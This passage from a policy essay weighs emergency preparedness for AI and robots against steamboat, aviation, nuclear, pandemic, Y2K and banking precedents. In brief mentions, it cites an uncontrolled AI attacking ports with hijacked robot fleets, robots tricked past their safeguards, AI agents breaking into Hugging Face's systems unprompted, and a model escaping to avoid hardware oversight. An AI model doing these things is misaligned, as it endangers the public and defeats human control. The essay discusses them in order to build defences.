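Perlo and colleagues also find it unclear what the regulation means by requiring that a machine can always be corrected to keep it safe. It could mean taking control at once or sending an update later. They argue that consumer-safety laboratories, which are used to testing materials and locks, cannot be expected to evaluate autonomous robots. Their complaint that the rules on safety records are contradictory seems less serious. The regulation requires records to be kept for a year and the EU's AI Act for at least six months, so a manufacturer that kept them for a year would satisfy both.

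### One flaw in many robots

The mass failures so far have been accidents. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), considers how an attacker could exploit a similar weakness. Robots that run the same software have the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way into one may be able to get into all the others with little extra effort. A single fake update could give the attacker control of thousands of robots, without the need to recruit human accomplices.

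In their worst-case scenario, an enemy state or an uncontrolled AI attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks while driverless vehicles block the highways to keep emergency services away. The Robot Insurgency exercise described earlier put players in a similar crisis.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences in a pyramid, with safe design at the bottom. A robot should cope with damage and programming errors, and if it cannot continue, it should move out of the way, such as to the side of the road. People should also monitor the crucial steps of hazardous work. The San Francisco cars that stopped in traffic lanes fell short at this level, although nobody had attacked them.

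The middle level is security. Physical protection stops people from tampering with a robot's controls or adding dangerous equipment, and cybersecurity keeps intruders out of its software. The top level is law, including liability for manufacturers, mandatory standards, limits on where robots may go, and outright bans.

Some of the measures they suggest would conflict in an emergency. They propose that robots accept software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, to make it harder to hijack a fleet wirelessly. But an urgent correction would then reach a robot only when it returned to charge. They also propose wireless receivers that would let authorities shut robots down or keep them away from refineries. Those receivers would need excellent security, because an intruder with the codes could stop every ambulance in a city. Waymo's new ability to instruct its whole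 fleet needs the same level of security.

The most restrictive option is to ban certain combinations of abilities. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that can move freely, handle objects skilfully and carry a computer powerful enough to run human-level AI (AGI). They suggest banning these robots from some sensitive places, and banning armed versions from all civilian use. More generally, they want designers to give a robot only the abilities its job requires, since a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hijacked humanoid.

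Most, if not all, restrictions on robots' abilities would have an economic cost, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. For example, a care robot that is too weak to hurt a patient may also be too weak to lift one. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because companies could design robots that fall just outside the legal definitions and inspectors could not examine millions of machines.

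Parts of the argument already hold, while others depend on future technology.

| Premise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many machines share the same software | True of robotaxi fleets |
| One problem can stop many machines together | Happened in San Francisco and Wuhan |
| People can trick AI-controlled robots into ignoring their safeguards | Researchers have demonstrated it |
| AI agents can break into a company's systems by themselves | Happened at Hugging Face |
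| Capable general-purpose robots are common in homes and streets | Depends on cheaper and better robots |
| An AI can direct huge numbers of different robots in an attack | Depends on future AI |

Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, and they do not estimate how likely an attack is. The paper came from the same RAND centre as the Robot Insurgency exercise, so the two are not independent warnings. The case for better safe stops and stronger security does not depend on AGI, since an ordinary criminal could exploit the same flaws, but the case for banning combinations of abilities depends on it much more.

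### A federal robotics commission

Officials need to understand robots to apply such measures. In 2010 and 2011, NHTSA had to find out whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly. It lacked the expertise, so it asked NASA, whose engineers found no electronic cause. *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014) argued that the government could not keep borrowing NASA engineers each time a machine's software came under suspicion.

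Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small federal body of engineers and legal experts that would advise other agencies, legislators and courts, and fund basic research. It would not make rules or punish companies, because he thought it was far too early for a general enforcement agency.

Calo complained mainly that each authority was learning about robots separately and making avoidable mistakes. Nevada's first driverless-car law, passed in 2011, defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it would have covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to replace the definition. He thought that robots as different as drones and surgical machines raised related problems because they all combine software with the power to cause physical harm, sometimes in ways their makers did not foresee.

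The obvious objection to a central robotics office is that existing agencies can do the work. Road regulators already know their field, and an office with broader responsibilities might not know enough about specifics such as brakes. Calo conceded that bodies such as NIST could in theory serve as repositories of expertise, but he expected this to make less sense as robots spread. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that he had not mentioned several efforts already under way, including the National Robotics Initiative. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* argued that bureaucratic precedents did not support his hopes for an advisory body.

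Events since then have supported both sides. NHTSA has found and pursued faults in driverless cars without a commission. But the National Robotics Initiative ended in 2022, and the White House's 2025 AI plan covered robotics only in a short section on manufacturing. At the end of 2025 the robotics industry was still asking for a dedicated federal office, mainly to help it compete with China. Vermeer and colleagues also called for new institutions to oversee robots, but wanted those institutions to have real authority.

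The case for relying on existing agencies is strongest for cars, which have a regulator with recall powers and long experience of crashes. Emergency officials could test next month how a robotaxi company would respond to a blackout, without waiting for Congress. The case is weakest for general-purpose robots, because one model of humanoid in the United States could come under the workplace safety agency in a warehouse, the consumer product regulator in a home and the medical device regulator in a hospital. An advisory commission could help the three agencies recognise a shared fault, but could not order the company to switch the robots off.

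## Steam boilers, aviation and nuclear power

Calo wanted a robotics commission before robots had caused a major disaster, but governments have seldom acted that early. The institutions that made steamboats, airliners and nuclear plants safer grew largely out of accidents, and in two of the three cases people had been dying for decades before an effective institution existed.

### Five-dollar inspectors

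Exploding steamboat boilers killed an estimated 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848, according to the historian Louis Hunter, cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but their laws applied only to travel within each state, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

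Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law in July 1838, less than three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. A federal judge appointed the inspector at the owner's request, and the owner paid the inspector $5.

Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and “The Democracy”*, explains why this failed. Inspectors competed for fees, and an owner whose boat called at several ports could choose the most lenient inspector. The law did not define a sound boiler. It threatened negligent crews with manslaughter charges, but juries were reluctant to convict. In the law's first decade, prosecutors brought only 18 cases and won nine, and six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled.

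Some of the rules may have made boats more dangerous. Crews had to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, which could apparently set off an explosion in some conditions. Owners also had to replace the rope in their steering gear with iron rods or chains, which made boats so hard to manoeuvre that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

In the eight months before August 1852, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. Congress then passed a much stronger law. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw local inspectors, who earned a fixed salary and could board a boat without notice. They tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed pilots and engineers, and could revoke those licences. Inspectors in one district could not cancel repairs that another district had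 ordered, so owners could no longer avoid repairs by finding a more lenient inspector elsewhere.

### Whether the 1852 law worked

In 1857 the *Baltimore Sun* reported 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after it. The earlier figure came from newspapers, which tended to exaggerate. Mashaw notes that in the late 1850s they reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier figure was inflated by the same proportion, the true number was about 800, and deaths still fell by about 60 per cent while traffic grew.

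Langlois and colleagues made a more careful comparison. They estimated how far passengers and crews travelled on the western rivers each year from 1825 to 1860, then fitted this equation:

*log(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b × year + c × log(age of boats) + d × log(people per boat) + e × law*

The last variable is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards, so *e* measures any sudden change once the law was in force. Their estimate of *e* was −1.05, which means about 65 per cent fewer explosions than the other variables would predict. They tested the 1838 law in the same way and found no effect.

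But the explosion rate on steamboats had already fallen by 93 per cent between 1825 and 1851, almost entirely without effective regulation. When Langlois and colleagues projected that trend forward, the actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. The law seems to have sped up improvements, some of which would have happened anyway.

The law may not account for the whole drop, because other changes came at about the same time. A new type of pump that kept boilers full of water while a boat was docked became common just before 1852. Knowledge about explosions was also spreading. In the 1830s the federal government had paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study them, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. Only 500 separate copies of their report were printed, but a government report that quoted it at length had a print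 run of 10,000 in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that such research may have saved more lives than the regulations did.

Both laws required inspections, but only the second had a measurable effect. Its inspectors did not depend on boat owners for their income and could keep an unsafe boat from carrying passengers. The auditors that AI companies are to hire under the White House accord will have much the same reason to be lenient as the inspectors of 1838, who depended on owners for their income.

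### Aviation's three sources of information

Aviation authorities learn from crashes, compulsory reports of lesser failures, and voluntary reports of near misses. Each source fills gaps in the others.

In 1926 Congress told the Commerce Department to investigate air accidents, but the department also regulated and promoted flying, so its investigators might have had to blame their colleagues. Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board in 1967, and a 1974 law separated it completely from the Department of Transportation. The board finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes. It does not write the rules or punish anyone, so it has no decisions of its own to defend when it criticises the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

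Crash investigators can explain one event in great detail, but only after people have died. Compulsory reporting covers failures that did not end in a crash, including those an airline would rather not disclose. Britain required reports of defects from 1964 and began a broader compulsory scheme in 1976, according to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*. The European Union has had a similar regulation since 2014. American operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents, but the United States has no compulsory scheme as broad as these.

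Protected reporting of near misses began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) recounts that the crew told their company, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

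The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over. Under the rules the FAA describes, someone who reports within ten days gets limited immunity from FAA penalties, except for crimes and accidents, and NASA may not tell the FAA who was involved. By about 2002, people had sent in more than 558,000 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS*.

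If a crash investigation finds that a pilot descended too early after mishearing an instruction, compulsory reports can show how often other aircraft have descended too early. In a voluntary report, a pilot can explain that two instructions sound alike over a bad radio, which the pilot might never admit to an employer. Voluntary reports are a poor way to count errors because nobody knows how many people stay silent.

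Granting immunity to people who report their mistakes lets some careless people escape punishment. When the FAA proposed to reduce this protection in 1979, a pilots' association told Congress that safety would suffer. Immunity makes most sense for honest mistakes that the authorities would otherwise never hear about, since they couldn't punish those anyway.

### Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulators asked for emergency plans long before the country had a serious accident at a nuclear power plant. From 1958, companies applying to run a plant had to outline how they would deal with a release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History of Emergency Preparedness* calls the early plans "vague and sketchy".

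On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but for several days officials did not know whether much more would follow. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It found that no community within five miles of the plant had an emergency plan. Federal agencies had been working on a national plan since 1974 but had not finished it, partly because they disagreed about who was responsible for what.

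The NRC had required the plant's owner to plan for a radius of only two miles. During the accident, officials hurriedly drew up evacuation plans for 10 and 20 miles. No hospitals were within five miles, but several were in the larger area, and their administrators said moving patients would take much longer than the few hours' warning the NRC expected to give.

The NRC's experts were also slow, taking about two days to recognise how badly the reactor's core was damaged. Some then wrongly concluded that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor might soon explode, although an employee of the reactor's manufacturer and some of their own colleagues had given them correct information. The head of Pennsylvania's emergency agency was left out of the governor's meetings from Saturday on, so his agency and local officials had to rely mainly on the news.

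The commission found that emergency planning had been a low priority, partly because regulators trusted the reactors' safety systems and partly because they did not want to alarm the public. Both motives could affect AI policy too.

### Plans as a condition of the licence

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island recommended that no new plant should get an operating licence until the federal emergency agency, FEMA, had approved the state's emergency plan. The NRC adopted a version of this in August 1980 in its rule *Emergency Planning* (1980). It would license a new plant only if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company and the authorities outside the plant could protect the public. If the NRC found serious faults in the plans for an existing plant, it would consider shutting the plant down unless the faults were corrected within four months. Local authorities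 also had to be able to alert the public within about 15 minutes of a warning from the plant.

The rule created two planning zones around each nuclear plant. Within about 10 miles, officials prepare to evacuate people or keep them indoors. Within about 50 miles, they prepare to keep contaminated food and water from reaching the public.

FEMA measures state and local plans against 16 standards and relies mostly on graded exercises held every two years, according to a notice in the Federal Register (1998). The exercises continue, and SMNewsNet's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026) reported that FEMA had scheduled one for Pennsylvania and Maryland at the Peach Bottom plant in late April 2026. Unlike the AI exercises that RAND ran, these have an outside examiner, and a bad result can put a company's licence at risk.

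Progress was slower than the rule suggested. Five years after the accident, authorities had written and tested plans for all 54 operating sites, but FEMA had approved only 24, according to GAO's *Further Actions Needed To Improve Emergency Preparedness Around Nuclear Powerplants* (1984). Some local communities were not participating fully.

Making a plant's licence depend on emergency plans gave companies a reason to help neighbouring communities prepare, but it also gave those communities something close to a veto. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in evacuation planning for the newly built Shoreham plant, which never operated commercially. In 1987 the NRC adopted the "realism doctrine", which assumes that officials who refuse to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. They probably would, but officials also did their best at Three Mile Island, and it was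 not enough.

### Fukushima and the size of the imagined disaster

Japan had emergency plans and held regular drills, but they assumed a much smaller accident than the one that happened on 11 March 2011. The Fukushima Daiichi plant was designed to withstand a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the wave that reached it was more than twice as high. The plant lost nearly all its power, and three reactors melted down.

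Japanese guidelines called for detailed evacuation planning within 8 to 10 kilometres of a plant. The government ordered people within 3 kilometres to leave on the first evening, then extended the order to 10 kilometres the next morning and 20 kilometres that night, so some families moved several times. The local emergency centre was 5 kilometres from the plant and had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, so its staff had to abandon it within days.

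Japan's parliamentary inquiry found that about 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March because of the evacuation. It also reported that regulators had resisted larger planning zones in 2006, partly because they feared worrying residents, much as American regulators had before 1979.

American plans could have the same weakness. During the accident, the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles from Fukushima, but at home it requires evacuation plans only within 10 miles of a plant. In *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012), campaigners asked it to extend this zone to 25 miles, and it refused in 2014. It argued that officials can expand a response beyond the zone if necessary. Expanding an evacuation this way is easier for people with cars than for hospital patients, and the Kemeny Commission had warned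 that no plan based on one fixed set of distances would be adequate.

A city that rehearses for 50 stalled robotaxis could repeat this mistake if it has no plan for 500.

### How long each institution took

| Institution | First serious harm | When it was working | Delay | What made it effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspection | Deadly explosions from 1816 | 1852 | 36 years | Salaried inspectors who could withhold a licence |
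| Independent air accident investigation in the US | First death of an aeroplane passenger, 1908 | 1967 | 59 years | Investigators who neither regulate nor punish |
| Protected near-miss reports | The same death | 1976 | 68 years | The regulator cannot learn who reported |
| Nuclear planning outside the plant | Three deaths at a US Army reactor, 1961 | 1980, with most plans still unapproved in 1984 | 19 years or more | Plants could lose their licence, and examiners graded the exercises |

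These delays depend heavily on the starting point. Few people flew in 1908, so a national system for reporting near misses would have had few to record. Measured from the accident that prompted each, the American reporting system took 16 months and the nuclear rule took 17. The 1838 steamboat law was faster than either but failed, so the speed of a response to a disaster is weak evidence that it will work.

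The successful reforms mostly used existing ideas. A Senate committee had recommended many of the 1852 law's technical provisions in 1840, and the NRC had published the 10- and 50-mile zones in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. The disasters persuaded politicians to adopt them. A government that cannot yet pass an AI emergency law could still have one drafted.

Safety institutions can also weaken as memories fade or priorities change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping a principle that had kept down people's exposure to radiation for 50 years, according to ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). By September it had nearly finished proposing a wholesale rewrite of its rules under a presidential order, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*. Some of the old rules may have cost more than they were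 worth, but a long period without accidents can make good rules look unnecessary too.

These three technologies are also a favourable sample, because each eventually got institutions that worked. A fair estimate of how well governments learn from disasters would include industries where people kept dying and little changed.

### Whether AI is like a boiler

Boilers, aircraft and reactors were easy for officials to find and count. In 1856 the steamboat inspectors reported examining 1,122 vessels. Each machine also took time to build, so a dangerous design spread slowly. When one failed, the harm was terrible but limited, and there was time to change the others.

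Some robots share these features. A robotaxi has a number plate and a known owner, and a city could make its permit depend on a graded exercise, as the NRC does with reactors. The comparison is weaker for the robotaxi's software, because the whole fleet shares it and one flaw can affect every vehicle at once, whereas a crack in a steamboat's boiler affected only that boat.

Unlike boilers, aircraft and reactors, copies of an AI model cannot be counted once its weights are public. AI also changes faster. Langlois and colleagues report that the western steamboat engine had reached its essential form by the end of the 1830s, so the inspectors of 1852 had a settled design to inspect. An AI regulator that took 36 years to become effective would have missed many generations of models.

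AI resembles early steam power in one respect: people put both of these powerful technologies to use before understanding well why they failed. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, by the software safety engineer Nancy Leveson, made this comparison for computer programs generally in the 1990s. One remedy, based on the Franklin Institute's experiments with boiler explosions, may be for governments to pay for research into failures and make sure that the people running the systems read it.

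A common reply to the claim that AI cannot be located is that its hardware can be. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make, and the buildings that house them use as much electricity as a town. Officials could register the chips, inspect the buildings and, in an emergency, cut the power. This reply works well for the largest developers, whose data centres are about as easy to find as a nuclear plant.

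Finding the building that houses the chips is less useful once a model has escaped or been stolen, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original, and the copy may be in another country. Finding the building also does not show what the chips are doing. An inspector could test a boiler with a pump and a gauge, but the same chips can run a weather forecast or a cyberattack, and an inspector would need access to the software or reliable records of its use to tell which.

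Congress learned how to regulate steamboats mainly from disasters, and thousands of people died in the meantime. The country could survive those losses, but if the worst AI accident would be too large to recover from, governments need to learn from smaller accidents first.

Aviation's protected reports are probably the easiest of these institutions to copy for that purpose, since they do not require anyone to count or locate the models. Two months before the Hugging Face break-in, an engineer who noticed the behaviour that led to it could have told a body like NASA's, which could have warned other developers and the companies that host their data. That would have helped only if the engineer had recognised the behaviour as a near miss, which is harder than it is for a pilot who has just missed a mountain.

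## Pandemics, the Year 2000 computer bug and the financial crisis

The steamboat and nuclear reforms mostly followed disasters. Governments prepared for pandemics and the Year 2000 bug beforehand, and real events then tested their preparations. In 2009, American bank regulators invented their own test.

### The wrong pandemic

In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. In *Module 1*, the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". By June 2023, Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19.

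British officials had good reason to rank influenza first. It had caused five pandemics since 1918, and experts across the Western world considered it the greatest danger of its kind. But officials wrongly assumed that no other disease could spread as widely. In the government's own risk assessments, the worst case for influenza was thousands of times larger than the worst case for other diseases.

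| Assessment | Deaths in the worst case for influenza | Deaths in the worst case for another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The lower figures came from SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. The government's scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything worse than a SARS-like outbreak. The health department used SARS as its only model anyway, so nobody planned separately for a new disease that spread as easily as flu. According to the risk assessments, the department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

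Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. The strategy planned for coping with deaths on this scale, on the grounds that it was almost certainly impossible to keep a new virus out or contain it on arrival. Britain therefore had no system that could expand quickly to test people, trace their contacts and isolate them.

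Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this fatalism was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had an interest in blaming the people who wrote it, but experience in East Asia supports his view. South Korea had an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. It then built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan drew similar lessons from SARS. Both found and isolated Covid-19 cases early. Their citizens, unlike Britain's, also remembered a recent epidemic, so the laboratories may be only part of the explanation.

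### What happened after Exercise Cygnus

British officials had a chance to learn from South Korea's MERS outbreak. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked about the South Korean outbreak, in which the authorities had quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and officials never completed the briefing paper or the comparison.

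Exercise Cygnus, held that October, was far larger, with more than 950 people taking part over three days, including staff from 13 government departments. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, when the virus had already spread, so participants could not practise stopping it. The report on the exercise found that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

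A committee of ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 without mentioning that conclusion, and never met again. A board of officials took over the work, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, with the pandemic well under way, 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus were still incomplete.

Several witnesses blamed the diversion of staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Former ministers replied that this work had helped by bringing in about 15,000 extra staff and increasing stocks of medicines. Both accounts may be true, but Hallett found that the board would have missed its deadline anyway.

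Few outsiders could complain about the delay. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the groups that plan for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils obtained the report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court. The Institute for Government's *Managing extreme risks* adds that departments had no plans for closing schools or supporting the economy. It also says that, because outside scrutiny was limited, preparedness was generally assessed only once a crisis had begun.

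Better plans would not have prevented every mistake, because ministers with a good testing system could still have hesitated over a lockdown. The Covid inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, found that governments' failure to act sooner could have led to more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, *Covid Inquiry*, 2025).

### The index that ranked America first

On 24 October 2019, weeks before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second, as Yamey and Wenham pointed out in TIME in 2020, when both countries were doing badly against Covid-19.

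NTI's *The U.S. and COVID-19* defended the index by saying its main finding was that no country was fully prepared. The American score of 83.5 out of 100 left room for serious gaps, but a ranking should at least put countries in roughly the right order. The Sustainable Development Report's *How much do we know about countries preparedness to respond to pandemics?* compared the index with a separate ranking of Covid-19 performance in April 2020 and found no correlation across 43 countries. Some other early studies found that countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths.

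Those comparisons were unfair in two ways. Rich countries tend to score well, but they have more old people, whom Covid-19 was more likely to kill. They also test more and record causes of death better, so more of their Covid-19 deaths appear in the statistics.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and then calculated:

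*mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over all ages of (US Covid-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)*

The denominator is the number of people who would have died if each age group had died at the American rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million people under 65 and 100,000 older people, and that the American death rates are 1 in 1,000 for the younger group and 10 in 1,000 for the older group. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000. If 3,000 people died, the ratio is 1.5, so the country did worse than the United States.

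Before the age adjustment, the correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11, close to zero. Afterwards it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer excess deaths. That correlation accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in excess deaths between countries. After allowing for national income, a five-point higher score was associated with a 0.21 lower age-adjusted excess death ratio.

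The result depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. Ledesma and colleagues used those from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre. When they substituted estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, the relationship disappeared. They argue that those estimates rely too heavily on reported deaths. They may be right, but some of the researchers had also worked on the index. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or death rates among the infected.

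Even on the favourable method, the United States, which the index ranked first, had only the 41st lowest mortality ratio of 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues blame differing state strategies, rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public, all of which can occur in a country with excellent laboratories.

### A deadline nobody could postpone

Many twentieth-century programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1950 by subtracting 50 from 99 to get 49, but a year later it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. Engineers feared that such errors would stop pension payments, corrupt bank records or shut down power stations on 1 January 2000.

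The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 bug. The federal government's share was more than $8 billion. Estimates for the whole world ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. These are rough because organisations often included new computers they would have bought anyway.

President Clinton set up a council in February 1998 to coordinate the American response to the Year 2000 bug, and appointed John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to run it. Koskinen had a small staff and worked mainly through existing agencies and industry groups. Congress passed a law that October to protect companies from some lawsuits over what they disclosed about their readiness, and a House subcommittee published letter grades for each federal agency. In Britain, a government-funded body called Action 2000 advised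 businesses. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in 1999 with United Nations support and World Bank money. Over the New Year, American and Russian officers watched missile-warning data together in Colorado so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for an attack.

The Year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, which removed the electoral problem that usually discourages preparation. Ministers could not leave the work to their successors, and voters would know on New Year's Day whether it had failed. Engineers also knew exactly what the fault was, and could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. An AI emergency would have neither a fixed deadline nor a known fault that engineers could test for in advance.

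### Success or waste?

The Year 2000 bug caused very few problems. A fault at a ground station interrupted intelligence from some American spy satellites. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

Critics took the quiet New Year as evidence that the money had been wasted. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that had done little, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, had no more trouble than those that had spent heavily. The US State Department had been worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and Ukraine beforehand. Many schools and small businesses in the countries that spent heavily were also fine, despite having done almost nothing to prepare.

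Defenders of the spending had several replies. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could copy methods others had paid to develop. Software companies sold corrected versions of their products everywhere, so an Italian firm that bought an update benefited from American repairs. Small firms mostly used newer machines, with simpler programs than those on the old systems that ran banks and tax offices. Some countries also did a good deal of work in the last few months of 1999.

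These replies explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. If the bug could have stopped power stations, somewhere that had barely looked for it should have lost power, so the predictions of collapsing infrastructure were probably exaggerated. But the wrong results in Sheffield came from a real fault that nobody had fixed in time, and engineers found many others in large financial systems when they moved the clocks forward. Repairing those systems seems likely to have been worth the money, unlike much of the checking of ordinary office equipment.

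The argument is hard to settle because few organisations published a list of the faults they found and the effects each would have had. A government preparing for AI emergencies could avoid a similar dispute by keeping such a list. If an inspector finds that a hospital cannot operate without one company's model, the list should include the number of patients a failure would affect.

### How the 2009 bank stress tests worked

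In early 2009 nobody knew which large American banks could survive the recession. Investors were reluctant to put money into any of them, which made all of them weaker. Regulators responded by examining the 19 largest together, testing each against the same hypothetical recession. These banks held two-thirds of the assets in the American banking system. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in his *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) that more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists did the work.

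The tests concerned capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Regulators wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one based on the forecasts of the time and the other on a deeper and longer recession. Each bank estimated its losses and income under both, and the regulators checked its figures against their own. They then assessed whether the bank would end 2010 with enough capital in the worse scenario. To meet one of their thresholds, a bank needed common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, worth at least 4 per cent of its assets after weighting them for risk.

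Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $6 billion of common equity. In the worse scenario it loses $9 billion and earns $5 billion, which leaves $2 billion. It needs $4 billion, so it has to raise another $2 billion before the losses arrive.

The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) put possible losses at the 19 banks at about $600 billion over two years. The banks would lose 9.1 per cent of the value of their loans, a higher rate than in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine banks already had enough capital, but the other ten needed $185 billion more as of the end of 2008. Asset sales, changes to their existing capital and higher income than expected had since reduced the gap to $75 billion. The ten banks had a month to write a plan and six months to carry it out. A bank that could not find private investors could apply to the Treasury.

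Regulators usually keep bank examinations secret. This time they published the results for each bank, because they thought the details would restore confidence. Investors could see how the regulators had reached their figures and how much each bank still had to raise.

American unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, above the 8.9 per cent in the tests' severe scenario, although the economy as a whole did better than that scenario assumed. The recovery also cannot be credited entirely to the tests, because the Treasury had already put $216 billion into the 19 banks.

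Congress passed a law in 2010 requiring regular stress tests. Regulators valued the tests as a way to look for weaknesses before losses occurred and to compare banks directly. The Federal Reserve could also stop a bank that did poorly on the tests from paying its shareholders.

Tests without those strengths have done badly. In July 2010 European regulators tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and four months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. For years the severe scenarios in American tests assumed low or falling interest rates, but rising rates ruined Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank was not yet required to take the test, and might have passed if it had been.

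### WannaCry and the case for using a crisis

The March 2026 Chatham House study drew on the financial crisis, Covid-19 and the WannaCry cyberattack to argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may have to wait for a crisis.

WannaCry was software that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the first evening by buying a domain name. The attack disrupted about a third of the hospital and health trusts in England's National Health Service and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many NHS organisations had not installed it. Some trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. Britain's National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but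 had not tested it with local NHS bodies.

Chatham House attributes much of the successful response to informal contacts between companies and the recently created National Cyber Security Centre. People improvised some of this cooperation during the attack, and the British government later gave cyberattacks a clearer place in its emergency system. But the study found that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. The central banks and finance ministries already existed in 2008, and even the Financial Stability Board, which governments created in 2009 to watch for dangers to the world's financial system, replaced an older forum.

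Covid-19 was a bigger shock than WannaCry and led to less cooperation than either of the other crises might suggest. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything, governments competed for vaccines, and they argued over where the virus had come from. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when:

- its cause is clear
- it hurts all the major powers about equally
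- it falls in a field with trusted experts
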